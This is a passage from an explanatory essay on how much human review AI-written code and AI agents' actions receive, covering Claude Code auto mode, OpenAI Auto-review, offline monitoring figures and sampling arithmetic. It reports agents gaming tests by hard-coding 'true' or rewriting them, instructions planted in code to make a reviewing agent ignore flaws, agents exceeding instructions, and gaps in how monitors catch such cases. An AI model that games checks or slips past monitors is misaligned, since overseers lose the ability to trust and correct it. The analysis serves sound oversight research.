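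Uber has built a tool called Code Inbox that assigns reviews to engineers, estimates the impact of each change, and encourages reviewers to pay extra attention to the risky ones. Orosz reports no results from it, so there is no public evidence that Uber's reviewers catch more of the serious defects than before.

Suppose the four-person team ranks its 72 weekly changes by risk and spends its 12 hours on the top 12, an hour each. If those contain 80% of the serious defects and a careful reader catches half, the team catches 40% of all serious defects. Suppose also that reviewing all 72 changes for ten minutes each would catch 10%. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 12 would contain only a sixth of the defects, and the team would catch about 8%. Ranking therefore helps only if the risk estimates are good, and a team that never reads the changes it ranks as low-risk can't tell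 whether its estimates are good.

Teams can judge some risks without AI. Holkeri suggests asking how much harm a bug would do, whether the team can reverse the change within minutes, and whether engineers will need to understand that part of the code later. A person would then read changes to payments or logins, but not a change to the colour of a button. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, from threedots.tech, describes often leaving code for the visible part of an application unread, as long as the result looks right and works, and keeping that code separate from the critical parts. Without that separation, a change to a button could also affect payments.

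### StrongDM's rule against reading code

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems, has a three-person AI team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief and a member of the team, explains what the team does instead.

The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents cheated. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. A language model judges each attempt at a scenario, and the team measures the fraction that would probably satisfy the user.

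The team had agents build imitations of six services that its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or paying fees. The team can also make the imitations fail in ways that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and writes in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that its demonstrations impressed him, but he found it notable that anyone would build security software from unread code. The team has published one of its programs, about 32,000 lines of code, so outsiders can inspect that one.

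The average that StrongDM measures is poorly suited to finding security flaws. If software wrongly grants access once in 10,000 attempts, 99.99% of attempts can still satisfy the user, and an attacker will look for the one that wrongly succeeds. Scenarios that test attempted break-ins would help, but only with attacks that somebody has already thought of.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI use for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At $120 an hour, $1,000 would pay an engineer to read code for more than eight hours a day. Part of the money pays for writing the code, but a team with this budget could still afford human reviewers. The team gives them up mainly for speed, since agents that don't wait for people can work through the night.

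### Limiting submissions: curl

Volunteer projects can't hire more reviewers, and outsiders decide how much code they submit to them. Osmani (2026) recounts in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. Nobody had time to review that much code, though it wasn't necessarily bad.

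The project behind curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, had the same problem with security reports. It had paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, and AI made it easy to send in plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to CoClaw, a secondary source summarising posts by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine. Each report, genuine or not, took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

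The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. A month later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that it was receiving substantially fewer reports. He was unsure why, because the project had moved its reports to a different website at the same time, a decision it was now reversing.

The relief was brief. Stenberg wrote in his weekly mail of 11 April 2026 that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. The team had received seven that week and confirmed one. By May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. These reports were far better than the earlier ones, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever. At the 2025 reading times, seven reports a week would take between 10 and 84 hours.

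Ending the rewards removed one reason to send careless reports, but it couldn't reduce the number of real flaws that people with better AI tools could find. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release for 14 October that would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The curl project had brought the date forward by a few weeks because one report revealed a significant flaw. A strict cap on submissions would have protected the team's time, but it might have kept that report out.

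### The argument for ending human code review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that software teams should no longer require people to read most code. He relies on earlier research and presents no new experiment. His argument has three premises.

He first claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. Agents can check a change against the whole codebase and its history, run the tests, and review every line with the same care at any hour. They can also share knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation when a change is merged. Much of his evidence on defects is indirect, since he relies heavily on tests of how well agents fix known problems, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

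His next premise is that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end, because AI-written code looks correct, its errors are hard to spot by reading, and careful checking takes so much effort that reviewers start approving changes without examining them. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and people read less carefully. The shortcuts described in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews support this, as does the falling share of reviews with comments at the company with the productivity target. But developers there still wrote comments on about a fifth of all changes, so human review had become less thorough but not a mere formality.

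Finally, he argues that human review now costs more than it saves. An engineer's time costs the same as before, but the automated reviewer leaves fewer defects for her to find. Under the break-even rule, she should get credit only for catching errors that the software missed. Suppose that 5% of changes contain an error that would cost the firm $10,000, an average of $500 per change. If the automated reviewer catches 80% of these errors, the expected loss falls to $100 per change. An engineer who catches half of the remaining errors saves $50 per change, which is less than the $60 cost of her half-hour review.

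But if the automated reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the engineer's review saves $75, which is more than her time costs. With these inputs, human review stops paying for itself when the automated reviewer catches 76%. If an error would cost $100,000, as it might in a payment system, human review pays for itself until the automated reviewer catches about 98%. Monperrus says the crossover has already happened but estimates none of these quantities, which surely differ between companies.

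His conclusion is also milder than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code that a named person must legally answer for. In practice this resembles Uber's ranking by risk, with no human reading the lowest-risk changes.

#### Defects that agents share

Monperrus acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of mistakes it tends to make when writing it. He proposes using several different agents and requiring them to agree. How much this helps depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose a change history contains 100 defects and one automated reviewer misses 20. A second reviewer that independently misses a fifth of defects would leave four of those 20. One that resembles the first might leave 15. A person who catches only half of the 20 would leave ten, so a mediocre human reviewer can add more than a good automated one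 that makes similar mistakes to the first. The developer who trusted two agents because they agreed hadn't tested whether their mistakes differed.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a comment or a name in the code that tell the reviewing agent to ignore a flaw. Monperrus calls this a new kind of weakness with no complete defence. This is a good reason for humans to keep reviewing code from strangers, which is most of what open-source projects receive.

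#### Loss of understanding

An agent's explanation helps an engineer who knows what to ask. Review used to give engineers some of that knowledge in advance, because they read the code as it was being built. One developer in the interviews spent a long time changing a font size because he hadn't written the code. Osmani asks how the engineer on duty will fix a failure at two in the morning if even the author can't explain how the code works.

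Holkeri sees this as a bet that future AI will be able to untangle code that today's AI makes too complicated. He cites a study of 807 open-source projects in which adopting an AI coding tool raised code complexity by about 41%, and the increase persisted. The bet may well succeed, since coding agents have improved quickly. But a company that loses it will find out when neither its engineers nor its agents can safely change an important system, and by then reviewing the next pull request won't restore its understanding of the code.

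Teams can preserve some understanding of their code without reading every change. Holkeri mentions group programming and weekly discussions of the system's design. Both also take paid hours, so a company has to subtract those hours to estimate fairly what it saves by ending review.

#### Accountability

Monperrus grants that legal and organisational rules assume a named person made the decision, and that automatic approval leaves a gap in responsibility when a change causes harm. To fill it, he proposes that people review uncertain or high-risk changes and that teams consider ethical questions when deciding what to build. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that rules like StrongDM's reverse how responsibility for software works, and that existing regulation is not ready for this change.

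Requiring a signature on every change would not solve this, because an engineer who approves 72 changes unread can't answer for them in any useful way. A company could instead hold someone responsible for deciding to release unread code, and require that person to show which tests the code passed. Holkeri says that something like this would meet the requirements of SOC 2, a common security audit. SOC 2 requires companies to control, test and approve changes before release, but it doesn't require a person to read them.

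Customers have less protection. If a flaw in access-control software lets an intruder into a customer's systems, the customer suffers most of the damage, and the seller pays only what its contract or a court requires.

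## AI developers' own use of human review

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to other firms and use large numbers of agents in their own research and engineering. In both settings, they have moved most of the checking from people to automated reviewers. Unlike most of the firms in the earlier cases, they have published some figures on how many errors these reviewers miss. Anthropic has also tested people on the same task.

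### Approval prompts in coding agents

Unlike a pull request, which shows a colleague finished code, an approval prompt interrupts the agent while it works. It asks the user to allow a single step, such as running a command or changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user then has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

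Users were much more likely to reject a plan, and turned down 39% of those the agent showed them. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make most decisions about what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to the agent. When the agent prompts them about a single command, they have to judge the kind of decision they usually leave to it.

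In June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly anything. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts, which are on by default, switched off.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping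 in when something looks wrong.

That may be true, but a user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the users missed.

### How people and software performed on the same commands

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides in the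 user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added very little as a second check on auto mode. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, so having both examine every command would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to catch.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Developers might look more carefully at work they care about, or less carefully when they are in a hurry. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently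 for different kinds of work.

Under the break-even rule, such approvals are worth little. Suppose a user spends 20 seconds on each prompt, which costs 67 cents at $120 an hour, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At a detection rate of 13.6%, checking pays only if the average dangerous action would cost more than about $4,900. If auto mode also checks the commands, the person adds only six catches in 1,053, and the average loss would have to exceed $117,000.

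Some mistakes on live systems are expensive enough to justify human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, though this depends on the reviewer reading the command properly.

### Auto mode and Auto-review

Auto mode lets harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. A classifier checks riskier ones in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands control back to the user.

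Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. A firm that designs an automated reviewer faces much the same choice as one that employs people, because each false alarm takes up somebody's time. In the tests Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Adding the second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

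OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and needs permission for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that frequent requests had led some users to switch off the restrictions, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve these requests.

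OpenAI illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, which left three requests for a person. At 20 seconds per interruption, a person would spend four hours on approvals without Auto-review and one minute with it. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in stops at about 200-fold.

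The error rates the two companies have published come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer.

| Reviewer | Test | Share of dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions | 83% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
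| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research | 93% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's instructions | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of planted instructions | 99.3% |

In the last of these tests, somebody has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, later ran its own version of this test with 720 attack attempts per model. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time without restrictions and 5.83% with Auto-review. Assuming Auto-review didn't let in any attacks that would otherwise have failed, it stopped about 70% of those that would have succeeded, compared with 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had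 succeeded without it, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resisted.

OpenAI says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which requires other kinds of monitoring.

Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer software to human review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* calls command-by-command review a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. When the classifier lets a destructive command through, the customer whose files it deletes is harmed first. Anthropic's comparison with human testers is still good evidence for the change, because the prompts that auto mode replaced caught so little.

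Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

### From flag to human reader

AI companies run too many agent sessions for people to follow each one. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which AI monitors read transcripts, the records of what agents did in each session, and flag suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged cases and decide what to do. Companies call this offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted, unlike auto mode, which can block an action beforehand.

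*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how much human reviewers read. The November report, from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, brings together figures that the companies had scattered over several documents. At Anthropic, monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50. The table also gives the time that reading would take at an assumed ten minutes per transcript.

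| Anthropic, per week | Transcripts | Share of all transcripts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts (implied by the flag rate) | 50–100 million | 100% | 8–17 million hours |
| Flagged by monitors | 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% | 17,000 hours |
| Read by people | 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% | 8 hours |

People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, not all of its agents' activity.

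Anthropic couldn't have people read every transcript, since that would take at least 200,000 full-time reviewers. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 420, equal to roughly an eighth of the company's workforce of more than 3,500. That would be very expensive, and most of the flags may be false alarms. But about two full-time reviewers could read 500 transcripts a week, so the limited supply of human labour doesn't explain why the company reads only 50.

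Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that 0.001% to 0.01% of the company's internal coding trajectories (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000) went to people for review. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings where it uses its models. The share is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's, but the two companies count different units in different months, so this doesn't show that OpenAI watches its agents more closely.

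All of these figures concern safety monitoring, which looks for signs that an agent did something it shouldn't have, such as tampering with a test of another model. They exclude ordinary checks of the agents' work, so an Anthropic engineer who reads an agent's code, runs it and asks for corrections isn't counted among the 50 readings. Anthropic says Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development, meaning they do most of a task while people supervise, correct and approve the results. So the figures don't mean that people see only one piece of work in a million.

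Ordinary checks can't replace safety monitoring, however. An agent could write good code but use a password without authorisation in the same session, and a colleague reading the pull request would see only the code. Safety monitoring can likewise miss a serious bug if the agent behaved properly while writing it.

### Idle agents and the slowest step

Anthropic has also measured how much time its agents spend waiting for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, so an employee who only supervised would have at most ten minutes for each agent hour. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

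Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for human input. If *w* is the share of a session spent waiting, and the agent becomes *k* times faster at its own work, the whole session becomes faster by a factor of

*1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)*.

If waiting for people takes up 80% of a session (*w* = 80%), an agent that works ten times faster makes the session only 1.22 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast agent would make it only 1.25 times as fast. Halving the waiting time would make the session 1.67 times as fast, and removing it would make it five times as fast. Once agents are quick, a company saves far more time by asking people fewer questions than by making the agents faster.

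The pressure to cut human review grows as a company automates more. Suppose a project has ten stages that take people one day each, and agents can do any stage in almost no time. Handing the first stage to agents shortens the project from ten days to nine, making it about 11% faster. Handing over the ninth shortens it from two days to one, doubling the speed. If review is the last stage left to people, it delays everything else. Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition makes this pressure harder to resist, because companies expect that an early lead in AI that builds AI will last. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work.

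But the idle-time figure may exaggerate the cost of review. An idle agent might be waiting for an approval, a new instruction or an employee who has gone home. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, who still has to be paid, an idle agent mostly delays work.

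Output can rise even when agents spend more of their time idle. Suppose an agent works for two minutes and then needs two minutes of an employee's attention. With one agent, each round takes four minutes, and the agent is idle half the time. If the employee looks after five agents in turn, each works for two minutes out of every ten and is idle 80% of the time, but the employee completes five rounds in ten minutes instead of two and a half. She then has no spare time, so the firm can get more done only if she spends less time on each agent's work or it hires someone else.

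Anthropic's employees spend some of their time managing agents. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to what the company calls meta-work, such as building tools that show what agents are doing, rose from 10% to 22%. Some of this work probably makes review quicker, but it also takes time that a firm would miss if it counted only the minutes its staff spend approving requests.

### The case for reading a selection

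If serious misbehaviour is rare, reading transcripts at random is unlikely to find it. Suppose one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts contains an attempt to sabotage the company's research. That would be 50 to 100 attempts a week, but someone who read 50 transcripts at random would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing one. If monitors ranked transcripts well by how suspicious they were, reading the top 50 could catch many of the attempts. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands also suggests that people shown a long run of harmless transcripts would soon stop noticing the harmful ones.

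The monitor can only flag problems it can detect. The 50 readings at Anthropic are of flagged transcripts, so they are a form of escalation and don't measure how many bad transcripts the monitor missed. Pistillo and colleagues list reasons to expect that it misses some: monitoring doesn't cover everything, monitors may share blind spots with the agents they monitor, and both companies have acknowledged weaknesses in their systems.

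Apollo is more worried about the employees who read what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors flag. It has tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review by inserting failures into real agent trajectories and counting how many the software missed. Neither company has published a comparable test of these employees. Anthropic wrote in August that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo could gain work from a rule requiring such tests, but the companies' own statements largely support its complaint.

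Without that number, a good monitor can make the whole system seem more reliable than it is. Suppose that monitoring covers 95% of agent activity, the monitor flags 90% of the serious problems it sees, the filter passes 80% of those to a person, and the person recognises 80% of the problems she reads. Together, these steps would catch about 55% of serious problems and miss nearly half, even though no single step looks bad. If the readers did no better than the testers who approved dangerous commands, the system would catch only about 9%. Trained reviewers reading transcripts already marked as suspicious should do much better, but nobody outside the companies knows how much better.

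Pistillo and colleagues propose to measure the combined rate directly. A company would plant flaws, such as backdoors in code, throughout its agents' activity and report the share that both the monitors and the people missed. Planting flaws only in flagged transcripts would test the people reading them but not the monitor or the filter. They caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

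### The time from flag to shutdown

Catching a problem helps only if somebody stops it in time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which adds up the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. Anthropic says its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment, but an agent can do a great deal in a week.

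OpenAI has disclosed a case in which people responded much faster. An agent contacted an outside chatbot, and the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Hiring more reviewers to pick up flags sooner could have saved at most three of the roughly 168 minutes.

The report doesn't explain the delay. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what had happened, or may have lacked the authority to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues infer from other company documents that reviewers are expected to dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though it's unclear whether that expectation applied here. A reviewer who can pause a run while she investigates would limit the damage, and a mistaken pause would lose only some time. Letting software stop the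 run would be faster still, but it would take another decision away from people.

They also think a lengthening response time could serve as an alarm for governments. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. That backlog is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week and its staff don't try to clear them. Many of the 5,000 would also have the same cause, which a reviewer might discover from the first few. The danger is that the filter leaves important flags out of the 50, and a response time calculated only from the flags people read wouldn't reveal that.

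A missed flag may also harm people outside the company. The developer pays for the wasted work if an agent spoils an experiment, but if the agent breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation bears much of the harm. Pistillo and colleagues warn that worse failures could affect the public. A developer that counts only its own losses would therefore review too little, for the same reason as an insurer that rarely pays for its wrong denials.

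People at both companies still make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they increasingly rely on work that agents have prepared. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, test how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals, and report any case in which an agent made one of the listed decisions. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which.

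## What oversight designs can do with limited reviewer time

A human-in-the-loop design depends on having a competent, attentive person at each consequential step. AI developers operate at a scale where nobody can supply that many people. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. A firm with fewer agents may be able to pay for a reviewer at each step, but those reviewers must still stay attentive for the whole shift and keep the skills the job demands.

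### Whether attention and skill last

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that because the machine handles the routine cases, an operator who mostly watches it loses track of what it is doing and gets little practice before she has to handle a rare, difficult case.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers often train models on people's approvals, which did not happen with Bainbridge's machines. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simple plans, which makes the next reviewer more likely to make mistakes.

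The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from neighbouring tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence makes it plausible that people who oversee agents lose skill, but it does not measure how fast. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. Anthropic's tests give this reply some support, since paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

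*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people find errors in an agent's work when they haven't watched every step. Its three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer.

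The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

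For the last study, the researchers built a display around that list and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The average time to catch an error fell from 271 seconds with the ordinary display to 230 with the new one. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

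With so few wrong answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. It would probably be lower in ordinary work. The participants knew that their job was to find errors, spent almost four minutes on each answer, and saw errors half the time. A reviewer who sees one wrong answer in a hundred has less reason to keep looking. The study lasted an hour per person, so it can't show whether reviewers lose skill over months.

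### Reviewing by level of risk

A firm can sort an agent's steps by risk and review only the riskiest, as software teams do when they read changes to payments but not to button colours. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a week, of which 200 are payments or deletions, and each step takes five minutes to review. Reviewing only those 200 takes about 17 hours a week instead of 833.

Sorting also helps the reviewer stay attentive. If 20 of the 10,000 steps are harmful and 15 of those are among the 200 she reviews, she sees a harmful step about once in every 13 reviews, compared with once in every 500 for someone reading everything. With fewer cases, she also has time for slower methods. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the agent's, and choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the step.

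The other five harmful steps go ahead unread. Some of them will look harmless to anybody writing the rules, as the estimated ticket price did. A rule that required approval for every assumption would catch such steps, but it would bring back the many requests that the sorting was meant to prevent. Steps can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent with permission to read the customer list and send email can leak the list by doing one after the other. Rules about single steps don't prevent this, so the firm also needs some that cover sequences.

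### What a clean sample proves

Reading 500 randomly chosen cases out of 100,000 costs 0.5% as much as reading them all. The results also provide evidence about the unread cases, and a short calculation is enough to work out how strong that evidence is.

If a share *p* of all cases contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

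*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is almost exactly −3. For a small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to *−p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*.

If reviewers check 500 cases and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A system that handles 100,000 cases a month could therefore make 600 errors in that time and still pass. The table assumes five minutes of review per case.

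| Clean cases | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Errors per million cases at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 42 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 250,000 hours |

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 500 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. That bound is useful when errors are cheap. If a wrong chatbot answer costs $40, the average loss is at most 24 cents per conversation. If an agent's worst mistake would cost $10 million, the same bound limits the average loss from it only to $60,000 per case, so the firm learns almost nothing. If that mistake happens once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, reviewers would need to check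 about 300,000 cases without finding the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a share *d* of errors, the chance that she finds one in a given case is *p·d*, and the bound rises to *3/(n·d)*. At a detection rate of 54%, if she finds no errors in 500 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.1%.

A sample also represents only the system and the cases from which the firm drew it. After an update, the firm has to restart its count of clean cases. Fraudsters can deliberately change the mix of cases by sending many more of a kind that a small sample missed. Under Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions, a clean record over the first 100 patients would still be consistent with an error rate of 3%.

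A firm is more likely to find a severe mistake if it samples more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm. But reviewers usually find these mistakes after the harm is done, so for rare and severe mistakes the firm needs to check the action beforehand or prevent it altogether.

### Planting known errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same method.

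If a firm plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 35, their detection rate is 70%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The firm can use that rate to estimate how many real errors they miss. If the reviewers also found 14 real errors, the cases they read probably contained about 20, of which they missed six. At five minutes each, the 50 planted cases take about four hours to review, plus the time needed to invent them.

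A firm can plant errors in the work under review and measure how many its reviewers catch. This doesn't directly save reading time, but it shows whether the review is worth the wages. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors, the firm can stop paying for the review or change the job until the rate improves. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planting also makes errors less rare, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

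The measured detection rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. They probably are, because a firm can plant only the kinds of errors it has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognize them. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors after review, since a planted claim denial must not reach a patient.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that testing reviewers with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the results. If a reviewer's pay depended on how many planted errors she caught, she could do well by rejecting almost everything, so the firm would have to count her false alarms too.

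Review times are easier to collect than results from tests with known errors, but only those tests can show whether reviewers who speed up have stopped reading or become better at the job.

### Automated reviewers and the people behind them

An automated reviewer doesn't lose concentration after fifty requests, and it saves people a lot of reading if it escalates the right cases. It can have other weaknesses, though, and some appear only when several agents work together.

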